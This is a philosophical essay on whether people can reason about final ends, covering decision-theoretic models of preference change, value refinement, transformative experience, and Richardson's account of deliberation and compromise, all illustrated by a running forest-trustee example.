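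Buckareff raises the objection that all this is ordinary prediction combined with a desire the person already has. The drinker predicts from past experience that he will enjoy a Guinness, and he already wants to enjoy his beer. On this reading, he has learned a fact about himself and applied it to an old end. Gilbert Harman had proposed a rule that favours such readings, which is that if theoretical reasoning alone can reach a conclusion, we need not suppose that a special practical kind was at work.

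Millgram accepts that this description is sometimes right. But he replies that a critic who wants to apply it everywhere must find both a prediction and an existing desire that fits it, and in an unfamiliar part of life there will often be no such desire. Someone who has never lived near a forest may have no desire about forests, and no more general desire she could use to judge her first winter there. If the critic is right, she could not make sensible plans about it, yet people in her position do.

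Buckareff is not certain that this answers the objection. A critic could say that she always had a very general desire, perhaps for whatever she would find rewarding, and that she learned over the winter what that was. But such a desire is as easy to suppose as Stigler and Becker's very abstract tastes. Pleasure can also mislead, as it can a gambler at a slot machine, so she would have to check what she learns against her other commitments. Even then, the critic can say that she gained no new end in the forest and only discovered what she had wanted all along.

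## Whether refining an end is only finding out what one already wanted

Ana now prefers a walking reserve to splitting the forest. A critic can say that she always did, but either hadn't noticed that such a reserve was possible or hadn't realised how much she would like it. Millgram's critics make the same objection about the newcomer to the forest. If critics can redescribe every apparent change of ends in this way, what looks like reasoning about ends is fact-finding, which the fixed-preference model already covers.

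For this redescription, a theorist describes the possible outcomes in enough detail to include everything Ana could care about, and assumes that she has a fixed ranking of them. Her ranking of a loosely described option, such as "a walking reserve", then depends on which detailed outcome she expects it to bring. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe this as the standard view in economics and political science. On that view, rational agents never change their ranking of fully described states of the world, and they change their minds about policies only when they learn which states those policies would produce. Changes that follow from new facts about the forest clearly fit this view. Treating what Ana learns about her own values in the same way is controversial.

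### Learning one's own utility function

In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot worked out how a person could learn about her own preferences. They represent what she doesn't know about her utility function as an unknown number. She starts with beliefs about its value and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, as she would for any other unknown quantity. The evidence may be only whether an experience turned out better or worse than she expected.

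Suppose the walking reserve is worth 7 to Ana if walkers leave a forest's wildness intact for her, and 3 if they don't. She thinks these equally likely, and the split is worth 4 to her in both cases. The reserve's expected utility is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5, so she would choose it if she had to decide now. But she could first spend a day in another forest that has walkers. Suppose her mood at the end of the day, good or bad, correctly indicates whether walkers leave the wildness intact for her 80 per cent of the time. After a good day, the reserve is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, so she keeps to it. After a bad day, it is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.8, so she switches to the split. Good and bad days are equally likely, so her expected utility with the trial is 0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.1. The trip is worth making if it lowers her utility by less than 0.1.

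Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. The more people invest early, the sooner they can determine the form of their utility function. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, treats adaptive utility theory as a generalisation of standard decision theory to people who begin unsure of their preferences, and says it had been little developed.

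The model fits Ben's year of walking well, and also a drinker finding out that he likes Guinness. But Cyert and DeGroot assume that the parameter has a true value from the start, so experience can change only a person's beliefs about it. Ana would have come home in the same good mood if the day among walkers had made her fond of them instead of revealing that she already was. The model therefore shows only that a theorist can describe her change as a discovery.

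### Values that leave a choice open

In *Value Structures* (2012), a chapter of his book *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi describes moral principles, professional obligations, loyalties and personal ideals as constraints on how a person may rank the options. These constraints seldom leave only one permissible ranking, so Levi does not assume that each person has a single ranking to discover. For example, if Jones owes Smith money, his obligation requires him to rank repaying her in cash and repaying her by cheque above not repaying her, but leaves open how he ranks cash against cheque.

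Levi stresses the difference between leaving a comparison open and ranking the options equally. If Ana were indifferent between the reserve and the split, any small improvement to one of them, such as a better view from the gate, would make her prefer that one. If her values leave the comparison open, she may still be undecided after the improvement.

Levi holds that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. As London and Mohseni (2025) summarise his procedure in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the person keeps every act that does best under at least one possible weighting of the conflicting values. If several remain, she uses further values to choose among them. Suppose Ana cares about fairness to the town as well as wildness. Closing the forest scores 10 for wildness and 0 for fairness, and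 opening it with roads scores 0 and 10. A split that scores 4 for both is not admissible, because under any weighting either closing or opening scores at least 5. A reserve that scores 6 for both is admissible, because it does best when the weights are about equal.

London and Mohseni object that inquiry in Levi's model can only settle the relative weights of fixed values. They want to show that people also gain by refining what they value, even before deciding on any weights.

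### Splitting an act into finer acts

They use "value refinement" to mean drawing finer distinctions among options and valuing each one separately. They use a version of decision theory, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. Any proposition can be divided into more detailed ones. Suppose Ana plans to restore the spruce plantation. She can divide this act, *A*, into felling the spruce and letting the land reseed itself (*A* and *B*₁), and felling the spruce and planting oaks (*A* and *B*₂).

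Before she thinks about it, she doesn't know how she will value the two variants, but she can have beliefs about this. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities she will give them, and let q be the probability that she would carry out the first if she simply did *A*. London and Mohseni assume that her present valuation of *A* equals the valuation she expects to have after refining it:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

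where E means the expected value, given her present beliefs. They call this the refinement reflection principle. If Ana expected to think more highly of the restoration after reflection, she ought to think more highly of it already, just as a forecaster who expects to raise tomorrow's estimate should raise today's. They also assume that she gives some probability to the two variants' differing in value.

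Under these conditions, if *A* is Ana's best current act, or tied for best, the expected value of her best act after refinement is greater than the value of *A*. This is because the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to both. If Ana does *A* without refining her end first, she gets the average, but if she refines it first, she can pick the larger.

Suppose she values the restoration at 5. She expects one variant to turn out to be worth 8 and the other 2, but doesn't know which, and without further thought she would be equally likely to do either. The reflection principle holds, since 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If she thinks first, she will find out which variant is worth 8 and choose it. The expected value of her best act is therefore 8, a gain of 3, although her average valuation of restoring the plantation hasn't risen. The gain depends on her being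 able to choose the variant. If the contractor decided whether to plant oaks, she would still expect 5 however much she refined her values.

The theorem has a well-known counterpart for facts. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that, under fairly broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility.

Thinking takes time, so London and Mohseni add a stopping rule. If the time each refinement takes is worth the same amount, the agent should continue as long as the next one is expected to gain at least that much. If Ana expects successive refinements to gain 3, 1 and 0.4, and the time for each is worth 0.5, she should make two and stop, for a net gain of (3 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) = 3. The rule assumes that each refinement gains less than the one before. That assumption fails for someone who has to answer a trivial question before reaching an important one. If Ana's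 first question were about signposts and answering it gained only 0.1, she would stop under this rule before asking what counts as human alteration.

### Dilemmas, games and bargains

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts between a person's own values. A doctor who values both honesty and compassion may think she must choose between telling a patient the truth and sparing him. If she distinguishes telling him bluntly today from telling him tomorrow with his sister there, she may find that the second is both more honest and kinder than saying nothing. She can then choose it without deciding how much compassion she would give up for honesty. According to the theorem, refinement has a positive probability of revealing such an act, provided the agent's beliefs already allow for a range of results in which one exists. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the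 result still gives her a reason to look for a better description of her options before weighing them.

In games, extra information can harm the person who gets it, because opponents may respond to it. London and Mohseni find that refinement can help even in a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to 0. Suppose Ana can fence the forest, and fencing it is worth 2 to her and −2 to Ben. She then distinguishes a fence with stiles, which turns out to be worth 3 to her and −1 to him, from one with barbed wire, which turns out to be worth 1 and −3. These values average 2 and −2, as the reflection principle requires, but Ana will choose the stiles, so the payoffs now add up to 2. Players who prefer the same variant drop the worse one, while those who disagree remain in conflict, but with a total that is on average no lower than before. The expected total in the best equilibrium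 (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone) is therefore above 0.

This result is narrower than it looks. Chess stays zero-sum however finely the players describe their moves. London and Mohseni's theorem requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs not be perfectly opposed, but their proof also assumes that these changes don't tend to go in opposite directions and that the two variants are interchangeable beforehand. The theorem concerns the players' total payoff, so one player may lose. Adding Ana's utility to Ben's also requires the comparison between people that Arrow rejected.

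London and Mohseni's bargaining result uses Nash's formula. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. The whole orange is worth 1 to each of them, and they get nothing if they fail to agree, so they cut it in half and get 0.5 each. Then they discuss what they want it for. Suppose the arborist gives a weight of 0.9 to the seeds and 0.1 to the rind, and the baker does the reverse. Half of each part is still worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to each person. If the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker all the rind, each gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. For simplicity, this example treats value as proportional to the share, whereas London and Mohseni assume that each extra piece is worth slightly less than the last. Both people gain because their weights differ. If both gave 0.9 to the seeds, they would still get 0.5 each, and if the arborist cared only about the seeds and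 the baker only about the rind, they would each get 1.

According to the theorem, both parties should expect to gain if they think they may turn out to weight the parts differently. But Nash's solution can leave one party worse off when more agreements become possible, and the proof relies on the claim that it never does. Suppose neither party can use more than 60 per cent of the seeds or of the rind. The arborist wants only seeds, while the baker gives 0.9 to the seeds and 0.1 to the rind. Half of everything is worth 0.5 to each. Once they can divide the parts separately, the baker gets all the rind he can use, worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and Nash's formula gives the arborist about 53 per cent of the seeds. The arborist's payoff rises to about 0.53, but the baker's falls to about 0.48. Smoothing the example to fit London and Mohseni's conditions barely changes these figures. The baker loses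 just as much if the roles of the seeds and the rind are reversed, so if he thought these two cases equally likely, he would expect to lose by refining.

The theorem holds here if we also assume that the two parties are equally likely to end up in either position. Each can then expect half of the total, which is at least 1. The old division is still available, so Nash's product is at least 0.25, and two payoffs with a product of at least 0.25 add up to at least 1.

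### Why the theorem suits both sides

A defender of fixed preferences can accept everything so far. London and Mohseni begin with an ideal agent who has considered every distinction and has a utility for each. The ordinary agent has only a coarse part of this utility function and fills in more of it by refining. On this reading, letting the land reseed was already worth either 8 or 2 to Ana, and she found out which by thinking.

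But London and Mohseni also write that inquiry "can alter values themselves". Elsewhere they deny that they are modelling "preference transformation", and describe the changes as specifying more precisely the commitments the agent already endorses. They recommend treating utility functions as provisional hypotheses, which suggests that there are facts that could make those hypotheses true or false. The proof can't show which description is right, because it uses only Ana's beliefs about the utilities she will have after thinking, and the algebra is the same whether or not those utilities existed beforehand.

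The difference does matter for whether she should want the gain. Suppose that instead of thinking about the plantation, she could take a drug that makes people love one way of restoring land, chosen at random, and loathe the other. She expects to end up valuing one variant at 8 and the other at 2. The reflection principle holds and the variants differ in value, so by the theorem the drug has an expected benefit of 3. Yet she would understand wildness no better than before, and nothing she cares about now gives her a reason to take it. The reflection principle does exclude a drug that would make her love everything, since she would expect her valuation to rise, but it doesn't exclude this one. London and Mohseni have careful consideration in mind, but their formal conditions don't distinguish it from taking the drug.

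The theorem therefore gives Ana a reason to refine only if she has grounds for trusting the valuations she will reach. A defender of fixed preferences would say she can trust them because they reflect her existing utility function more accurately, while a follower of Richardson would say it is because they fit better with the rest of what she cares about.

London and Mohseni's main example supports the fixed-preference view. The arborist wants the orange's seeds to propagate a rare tree, and the baker wants its rind to flavour pastries. They learn from their conversation which parts of the orange serve these ends, but the ends themselves don't change.

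### Was there a fact about the walking reserve?

Ana's case is less clear. Before she specified "wild", did she rank the walking reserve above the split or below it?

A defender can say that whatever she would have chosen if offered the reserve a year earlier was her preference, whether or not she knew it. But a disposition to choose has to be fairly stable to count as a ranking. She might have accepted the reserve after a walk past the spruce plantation, which nobody visits and which she has never thought wild, and refused it after a morning alone by the stream. If so, her choice would have depended on which part of the forest she had in mind. Levi's description would then fit her better than Cyert and DeGroot's, because her values permitted both rankings and there was no true one for her to estimate. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) similarly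 question whether people facing major life decisions have any preferences to decide over.

The defender can reply that Ana's true ranking is the one she would reach after considering every relevant case in every order. If different orders led to different rankings, there would be no single ranking to discover. If they all led to the same one, this might be because the reasons for it are better. But then the defender has defined Ana's utility function as whatever ranking good reasoning about her ends would produce, which concedes that she can reason about ends.

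A defender could go further and include Ana's thoughts in the outcomes, so that she has always preferred the reserve if she thinks of the spruce first and the split if she thinks of the stream first. But a theorist could construct an unchanging preference like this for anyone, however often and for whatever reason they changed their mind. Such a preference is compatible with reasoning about ends, so it can't show that people reason only about means.

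The other form of the objection, that Ana had merely overlooked an option, is partly right, since the reserve was missing from the trustees' list. London and Mohseni's model cannot distinguish noticing an option from refining an end. They treat all the acts a person hasn't thought of as one catch-all act, roughly "do something else", so noticing a new option is itself a refinement. For Ana these were separate steps, because after noticing the reserve she still had to decide whether a forest with walkers in it was wild.

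### Transformations

Some changes of preference are neither discoveries nor specifications. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy. He had predicted his new preferences correctly, so he didn't discover them by having the child. They also weren't a more definite version of his old ones, since he had wanted to avoid becoming such a person.

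The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences of this kind personally transformative. She argues that some of them also teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, such as what it is like to be a parent. When an experience does both, it is hard to say afterwards whether the new knowledge or the transformation changed the person's mind.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects what he calls the "Unchanging Utility Solution", the attempt to redescribe such changes. In a Cardiff University article of the same title, he gives the example of people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child but come to value it above almost everything else once the child arrives. He also cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice treat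 her past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their values. This method allows her preferences to change over time but takes each self's values as given, much as Harsanyi takes each member's, without assessing whether the later self has understood anything better than the earlier one.

Dietrich and List offer a model of how preferences can change without new information. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. Under two conditions, and if at least three dimensions are capable of affecting the agent's preferences, the utility of an option *x* is the sum of its values on the dimensions that currently motivate the agent:

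u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S

Here S is the set of motivating dimensions, x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j gives the value of that position. Suppose the reserve scores 7 for freedom from machines and −4 for freedom from people, while the split scores 4 and 0. If Ana cares only about freedom from machines, she prefers the reserve, by 7 to 4. If she also starts to care about freedom from people, she prefers the split, by 4 to 3, even though she already knew that walkers would come.

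The critic may answer that the values v_j never change, so Ana has fixed preferences after all. But she cannot consult them as she can consult her ends, since according to Dietrich and List people are typically unaware of the preferences they would have if other dimensions motivated them. Their examples are also hard to explain as learning. In one, a businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. In another, someone who grows rich stops caring about matters that affect the poor, though he has forgotten none of the facts. The model does not explain why a dimension starts or stops motivating someone, so it represents a change caused by a good argument in the same way as one caused by a plane crash.

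Decision theorists need not explain such cases as learning. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares a model in which only information changes, one in which prior beliefs can change too, and one in which fundamental desires can also change. Anyone who holds that fundamental desires stay fixed therefore needs a further argument, such as that the theory is simpler. But to explain every change as learning, a theorist may have to credit people with beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, which would make the theory complicated.

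### Evidence that could tell them apart

If these are real differences, they should show up in what people say and do. The following tests could help to show which kind of change Ana went through:

| Test | Discovery | Specification | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer her the reserve before she has thought about what "wild" means | She soon settles on the ranking she will have later | She hesitates, and small improvements to either option do not decide it | She gives a clear ranking, but not the one she will have later |
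| Have her consider the same cases in a different order | She reaches the same ranking | She may reach another ranking that she can also defend | The order matters less than what she lives through |
| Describe the later ranking, and the reasons for it, to her earlier self | She recognises it as her own | She accepts it as one good version of her end | She rejects it, or cannot see its appeal |

None of these tests is decisive by itself. If Ana reached the same ranking in every order, that might be because she had it all along or because the reasons for it are good. Pupils who learn long division get the same answers without having known them beforehand. To show that Ana discovered her ranking, a researcher would also need evidence that she had it before she thought the matter through, such as earlier choices that it explains.

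People sometimes produce such evidence themselves. Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein that advises anyone who cannot decide to spin a penny, because while it is in the air they will suddenly know what they are hoping for. She also reports that Phoebe Ellsworth was using a balance sheet to decide whether to take a job at another university when, halfway through, she noticed that it was not coming out right and that she would have to find more pluses for the other side. Ellsworth seems to have had a preference already, or she would have had no reason to think the answer wrong. The penny is weaker evidence, because a person might form the hope while it is spinning.

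Psychologists have argued more generally about whether people construct their preferences as they choose or maximise a utility they already have. The second view was the standard one, and researchers on decision making developed the first in opposition to it. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift hope to combine the two, and Ana's case suggests that this is sensible. She discovered something about herself when she put her old opinions about the plantation and the stream path into words, but the sheepfold left her a real choice about what to revise. If her ranking of the reserve would also have varied with the part of the forest she had in mind, the critic is right about the plantation but wrong about the reserve.

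## How several people can reason about ends together

On Richardson's account, each deliberator is sovereign over her own ends, so if a forest has two trustees, Ana and Ben, each is sovereign over their own. A walking reserve suits both Ana's version of "wild", which rules out lasting human alteration, and Ben's version of "open", which lets anyone come to know the forest on foot. But suppose Ben now thinks about people who use wheelchairs, and wants them to be able to reach the stream. They would need a firm path, which is a lasting alteration. The two ends now conflict, even though each fits the rest of what its holder cares about.

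### Disagreement as an obstacle

The last part of Richardson's 1994 book addresses a fourth obstacle to reasoning about final ends, that people who deliberate together may disagree deeply. Garver finds this obstacle less philosophical and more plainly practical than those of scope, system and source. In *Interpersonal deliberation*, Richardson (1994) points out that much actual deliberation involves several people, and that even someone deciding what to do with her own life may ask others for advice. He also expects a gain in objectivity, because reaching an understanding of an end that several people can accept requires more objectivity than deliberating alone, though he does not equate objectivity with agreement.

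In *Dialectical softening* (1994), Richardson gives another reason for discussing disagreement, which is to defend his account of individual deliberation. A person of mixed upbringing may have absorbed clashing first principles from two cultures. If reasoning cannot resolve the clash between people from those cultures, it cannot resolve the same clash within her, and his account fails in her case.

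*Disagreement in concept and in practice* (1994), another chapter of the book, argues that the closer we come to explaining a deep disagreement by saying that the two sides have entirely different concepts, the less disagreement is left to explain. If Ana's and Ben's concepts of wildness had nothing in common, they would not disagree about whether the forest was wild, because they would be talking about different things.

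Richardson traces the difficulty of reasoning together to three kinds of difference between people. They may have different aims in trying to understand something, with no common measure for those aims. They may treat different claims, which he calls hardened propositions, as axioms. And they may have learned what their words mean from different examples, or tacit exemplars, that they no longer notice. He thinks people can deal with their differing aims as they deal with any other ends that lack a common measure. For hardened propositions, he proposes a method called dialectical softening, which makes use of their dependence on exemplars.

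Suppose Ana starts from the belief that a wild place is one that people leave alone, and Ben from the belief that closing land to people is unjust. Neither can derive their belief from anything more basic, but they can still discuss them by asking each other where they came from. Ana learned what wildness was on a faint path by a stream, and when she describes it she notices that her best example of a wild place has a child walking through it. Ben learned what closed land was when a gamekeeper chased him off an estate where the owner's guests were picnicking. When he tells the story, he notices that he minded being shut out of a place that others could enter, which is no objection to a place that nobody enters.

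Tracing an axiom to its origin doesn't always weaken a person's commitment to it. Ana might have found that her example supported the axiom exactly. Richardson's own case, a disagreement about the treatment of rape victims in Pakistan, is also much harder than a quarrel about a forest. In *Realizing rationality*, Richardson (1994) concedes that exemplars are the hardest barrier, because people find it difficult to become fully aware of them or view them critically. He adds that these tacit commitments can also guide people subtly, and that having to choose can bring them to light. But he thinks people will need institutions to help them do this, and his next book on the subject dealt with government.

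### Private ends and official means

In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson criticises a familiar division of labour in which citizens have private preferences, the legislature combines these into goals, and officials find the most efficient means to the goals. Klosko's review essay *Democracy and Liberty* (2005) sets out Richardson's objections. People have not completely thought through their preferences, so discussion may change them. Nobody knows the preferences of everyone affected. Adding preferences up also requires a common measure for values that may have none.

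Another objection is that a legislature in a large modern state cannot, according to Richardson, set goals that are both definite enough to settle what officials should do and flexible enough to suit changing circumstances. Suppose the trustees hire a warden and tell her to keep the forest wild and open. A riding school then asks to bring horses. Horses are not machines, but their hooves cut deep ruts, and the children who ride them may love the forest. Her instructions don't settle the question. If she admits the horses, she has decided part of what "wild" and "open" will mean, though her job was only to find ways to achieve the trustees' goals.

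Correcting the warden at the end of the year, as a defender of the division might suggest, would require the trustees to decide what they thought about horses, so they would be refining their ends after all. Until then, she would be deciding for them. Richardson, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, calls this domination when the power is arbitrary, meaning that nothing makes its holder act for reasons that the people subject to it can accept. Klosko notes that existing law already addresses this danger. In the United States, the Administrative Procedures Act of 1946 requires agencies to publish draft rules and receive public comments, and a 1990 law provides for groups that a rule would affect to help draft it. Richardson wants citizens to help set the aims of policy in this way, and not only to comment on the means.

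Richardson (2003) argues in *Democratic Rule Must Be Reasoned* that citizens must rule by reasoning with one another. He thinks other supporters of deliberative democracy have focused too narrowly on their dispute with theorists of aggregation, against whom they insist that discussion changes preferences. It does so in several ways. Patrick Henry won over the Virginia Assembly in 1775 by argument. Publicity about endangered species led people to care about animals they had never heard of. Some United States senators who had not heard of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge before the 2000 presidential campaign probably soon had a view about drilling for oil there. A defender of fixed preferences would call the last two cases learning rather than reasoning about ends.

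### Joint intention

As trustees, Ana and Ben need to decide what they will do together, which requires a joint intention and not just a shared desire. In an example of Kant's, two rulers both want Milan, but each wants it for himself. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, people who share an activity each intend that they do it together. Ana has such an intention if she intends that she and Ben run the reserve, and not merely that the reserve exist. John Searle thinks that each of them must have an intention of the form "we intend".

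Richardson, who wrote the essay *Democratic Intentions* (1997), treats democratic deliberation as a way of forming joint intentions. This explains why people can keep reasoning together after they reach an agreement. If a storm brings down forty trees in a forest, trustees with a joint intention can ask what they are trying to do there and whether clearing the trees would serve that aim. If they had instead tossed a coin for the forest, the winner would decide, with no shared aim to consult. Joint intention does not require unanimity at every step. Richardson accepts that citizens will have to vote on contentious matters, and the losing side can still intend that everyone carry out the result.

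But people can share an intention without sharing an end. Ana and Ben might both intend that they run the reserve together, Ana because it protects the owls and Ben because it gives the children somewhere to go. To find out whether they have reasoned about their ends, one has to look at how each came to support the plan.

Richardson wants this discussion to be "truth-oriented". Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety?*, explains that on this view some decisions are better than others, whichever one the procedure produces, and citizens should try to find the better ones. Richardson thinks they would otherwise each be exerting a share of brute power rather than reasoning together. When Ben says that a forest closed to wheelchairs is not open to everyone, he must mean it as a claim that could be right or wrong, not as a tactic for getting his path.

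### Four ways to settle the forest

People who look for the right answer together may still fail to agree on it. Richardson thinks they should then compromise. In what he calls a bare compromise, the parties change what they support but not their ends. In a deep compromise, they also revise their ends.

Suppose a visitor finds a firm path through the southern part of the forest to the stream, and no sign that anyone goes north of the stream. The trustees could have arrived at this arrangement in four ways.

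Ana and Ben may have a modus vivendi, an arrangement people keep only while the balance of power or interest makes it worth keeping. Ben laid the path without asking. Ana would like to sue, but the court might sell the forest, so she leaves the path alone, and Ben doesn't risk extending it.

They may have struck a bargain in which they split the forest by contract and Ben built the path in his half. Each would have judged the contract by the same preferences as before and signed because it was better than no deal.

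They may have made a bare compromise on principle. Ana still thinks the path spoils the forest, and Ben still thinks people should be able to go everywhere, but each gives way because they believe the other trustee has an equal right to a say. Christian Rostbøll defends such compromises in *Democratic Respect and Compromise*, arguing that a policy can gain legitimacy from the respect citizens show one another in compromising, apart from any good consequences. Zanetti (2011) asks what it takes for people to relinquish their moral commitments or "at least to bracket" them, and bracketing describes Ana's position well.

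Finally, they may have made a deep compromise. The mossy sheepfold had left Ana free to rule out either every lasting alteration or only those that stop the forest from renewing itself. Ben could likewise ask either that everyone may go everywhere or only that nobody be kept out of a place others may enter. Partly out of regard for each other, Ana adopts the version that allows a narrow path, and Ben adopts the version that allows a part of the forest where nobody goes.

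This example suggests that Ana can revise her end partly out of regard for Ben and still be specifying it. The revision may seem to be an exception instead, because Ben's wishes seem irrelevant to what wildness is. But her regard for him only helped her choose between versions that her other commitments left open, and either version would have added content relevant to wildness. If all her other commitments had been reasons against the path, the same regard would have given her a reason to put up with it, which would have been a bare compromise.

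The four outcomes look the same on the ground, but they would come apart if circumstances changed:

| Outcome | If Ana became the stronger party | If Ben lost interest in the forest | What Ana seeks for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus vivendi | She digs up the path | She digs up the path | A forest without lasting human alteration |
| Bargain | She keeps the contract while it binds her, then demands more land | She buys his half and digs up the path | A forest without lasting human alteration |
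| Bare compromise | She leaves the path, because Ben's right to a say never depended on his strength | She digs up the path | A forest without lasting human alteration |
| Deep compromise | She leaves the path | She leaves the path, because she no longer thinks it spoils anything | A forest that can renew itself |

An agreement is a compromise rather than a modus vivendi if the parties would keep to it after the balance of power changed. Whether the compromise is bare or deep depends on what Ana would do if she had nobody left to accommodate.

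An economist might object that regard for others fits easily into a fixed-preference model. Let Ana's choices depend on her own utility plus a fraction α of Ben's:

V_Ana(x) = u_Ana(x) + α × u_Ben(x)

If closing the forest is worth 10 to her and 0 to Ben, the reserve with the path is worth 7 to her and 8 to him, and she gives his values a weight α of one half, then closing scores 10 and the reserve scores 7 + 4 = 11. She chooses the reserve without revising how much she herself values either option. But if Ben stops caring, the reserve scores only 7, and she prefers closing. A model with a fixed α therefore describes a generous form of bare compromise. In a deep compromise, the value she herself places on the reserve has changed. An economist can record that change too, but only by dropping the assumption that deciding leaves her preferences as they were.

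The test has limits. The trustees may not know what they would do in circumstances they have never faced. They may also have a motive to mislead each other, since Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that group members who disagree and care about the outcome have incentives to misrepresent their preferences. Ana might pretend to have changed her mind in the hope that Ben will actually change his. Finally, the categories can overlap, since someone might begin with a bargain and keep it out of respect.

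Kirshner (2018), in *Compromise and Representative Government*, is sceptical about applying such ideas to legislatures, where representatives do the compromising. This doubt is especially serious for deep compromise. If Ana were negotiating for a wildlife society with nine hundred members, she could sign an agreement that bound them, but she could not revise their ends for them. Unless the members went through similar reasoning themselves, the society would have made a bare compromise, even if Ana had revised her own ends.

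### From two people to a shared norm

In *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018), Richardson describes how something that two people work out could come to bind everyone. The book is about moral duties rather than ends in general, but it relies on the same idea of specification. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, explains that Richardson uses "articulation" in the engineering sense, in which the parts of an articulated body can move partly independently. Richardson thinks that morality may have a timeless core, and that people can build new parts onto it where it leaves a question open. His examples include a norm that researchers developed about when a clinical trial may give some patients a placebo, and what grandparents owe their grandchildren.

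The process has three stages. It begins with a right that leaves open what someone must do to respect it. Suppose the trustees' neighbour has a right that they take reasonable care to stop trees from falling on her house. Ana wants dead trees to stand until they fall, and morality doesn't settle how many of them "reasonable care" covers. The trustees have to act somehow, so they must use their discretion. They talk to the neighbour and decide that each autumn they will inspect every tree tall enough to reach her roof and leave the others alone. Richardson says that in doing so they exercise a moral power to specify their duty.

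At the next stage, other people with woods beside houses notice the arrangement and copy it until it becomes the usual practice. Finally, the moral community ratifies the norm, without needing a meeting, when there is broad and inclusive recognition that it is a "reasonable response to a moral problem". After that, even a landowner who has never heard of Ana and Ben has a duty to inspect the trees within reach of the house next door.

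Cruft likes this relaxed picture of how an unorganised group can act, but doubts that the trustees are exercising a power. He compares two ways of changing what someone ought to do. If he trips and hurts himself in front of you, you must now help him, but only because his fall triggered a duty you already had to help people in need. If you promise to call him on Sunday, you create a duty by intending to create it. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he holds that exercising a power requires an intention to create the duty. Yet Richardson says that people specifying a duty must not believe the important questions before them are morally indeterminate, because that belief would almost surely undercut their effort to be conscientious. In that case they think they are discovering their duty, so they can hardly intend to create it. Perhaps their agreement only triggers a standing rule that people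 should do what those involved conscientiously think right.

Cruft suggests that Richardson drop the requirement of ignorance. People can recognise that a question is open and still take every relevant consideration seriously. They can also proceed more carefully because they are unsure whether they are discovering an old duty or making a new one. This seems right. Ana knew she had a real choice about the sheepfold, and knowing this did not make her careless.

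Cruft raises two further questions that bear on the forest. He sees no reason why only duties that correspond to rights should need specifying. Someone who destroyed an uninhabited planet would breach a duty without wronging anybody in particular, and the duty to respect nature may be similar, so Ana's concern for wildness might have no place in Richardson's first stage. Cruft also asks whether later generations could reject a norm once the community has ratified it. Richardson suggests in most places that the community's power only fills gaps, but in one passage he allows that future generations could undo any new norm. Cruft prefers the gap-filling view, though he admits that it might let past people bind everyone who comes after them. If joint reasoning about ends is to remain open to revision, as Richardson's account requires of individual deliberation, then allowing future generations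 to undo norms fits better.

### Must the search for truth succeed?

Richardson asks citizens to seek correct decisions. In his view, a decision is legitimate because it results from a fair process in which people tried to get things right. He does not base the case for democracy on their succeeding, which he calls a "rickety" support, because voters may be selfish and demagogues may mislead them.

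Estlund argues that this position is unstable. If democratic decisions don't have to be better than chance, and fairness is what matters, citizens could choose policies by lottery, which is perfectly fair and much easier. Richardson could appeal to people's right to make their own mistakes, but the victims of a collective mistake are often people who opposed it. In Estlund's example, a majority cuts taxes so deeply that city schools fail while other schools keep running, and the pupils who suffer did not choose the cuts. If someone proposed that a wiser elite should govern instead, Richardson would have to explain why the majority's right to decide matters more than the pupils' claim to just treatment.

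Someone who reasons about ends can partly answer that a lottery can pick a policy but can't improve Ana's understanding of wildness, so the trustees would lose something by tossing a coin even if it picked the same plan. But this reply assumes that talking to Ben tends to improve her understanding, not just change it. That is itself a claim that reasoning together tends to reach better answers, which is the claim Estlund says Richardson needs. It doesn't help to say that the people's decision makes the answer right when a question is truly open. A coin could settle such a question too, so conscientious thought has an advantage only if it is likely to settle it better.

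Richardson can make a modest claim of this kind without giving up much. Estlund accepts that actual democracies may perform badly, and points out that a standard is not wrong just because people are unlikely to meet it. He needs to claim only that public reasoning would do better than chance under favourable conditions. But he has not established that claim. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) agrees with a critic that he had done little to defend the view that democracies tend to decide well. Evidence about how discussion changes people's preferences is therefore relevant to the philosophical dispute.

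### Too many evenings

Klosko accepts much of Richardson's case but thinks his proposal asks too much of citizens. He says that many legislators do not read the important bills they vote on, and that American agencies produce tens of thousands of pages of rules a year. Rousseau imagined peasants deciding the affairs of state under an oak tree, but their laws were few and simple. Klosko adds that when citizens take part in making administrative rules today, they too often do so to keep something out of their neighbourhood.

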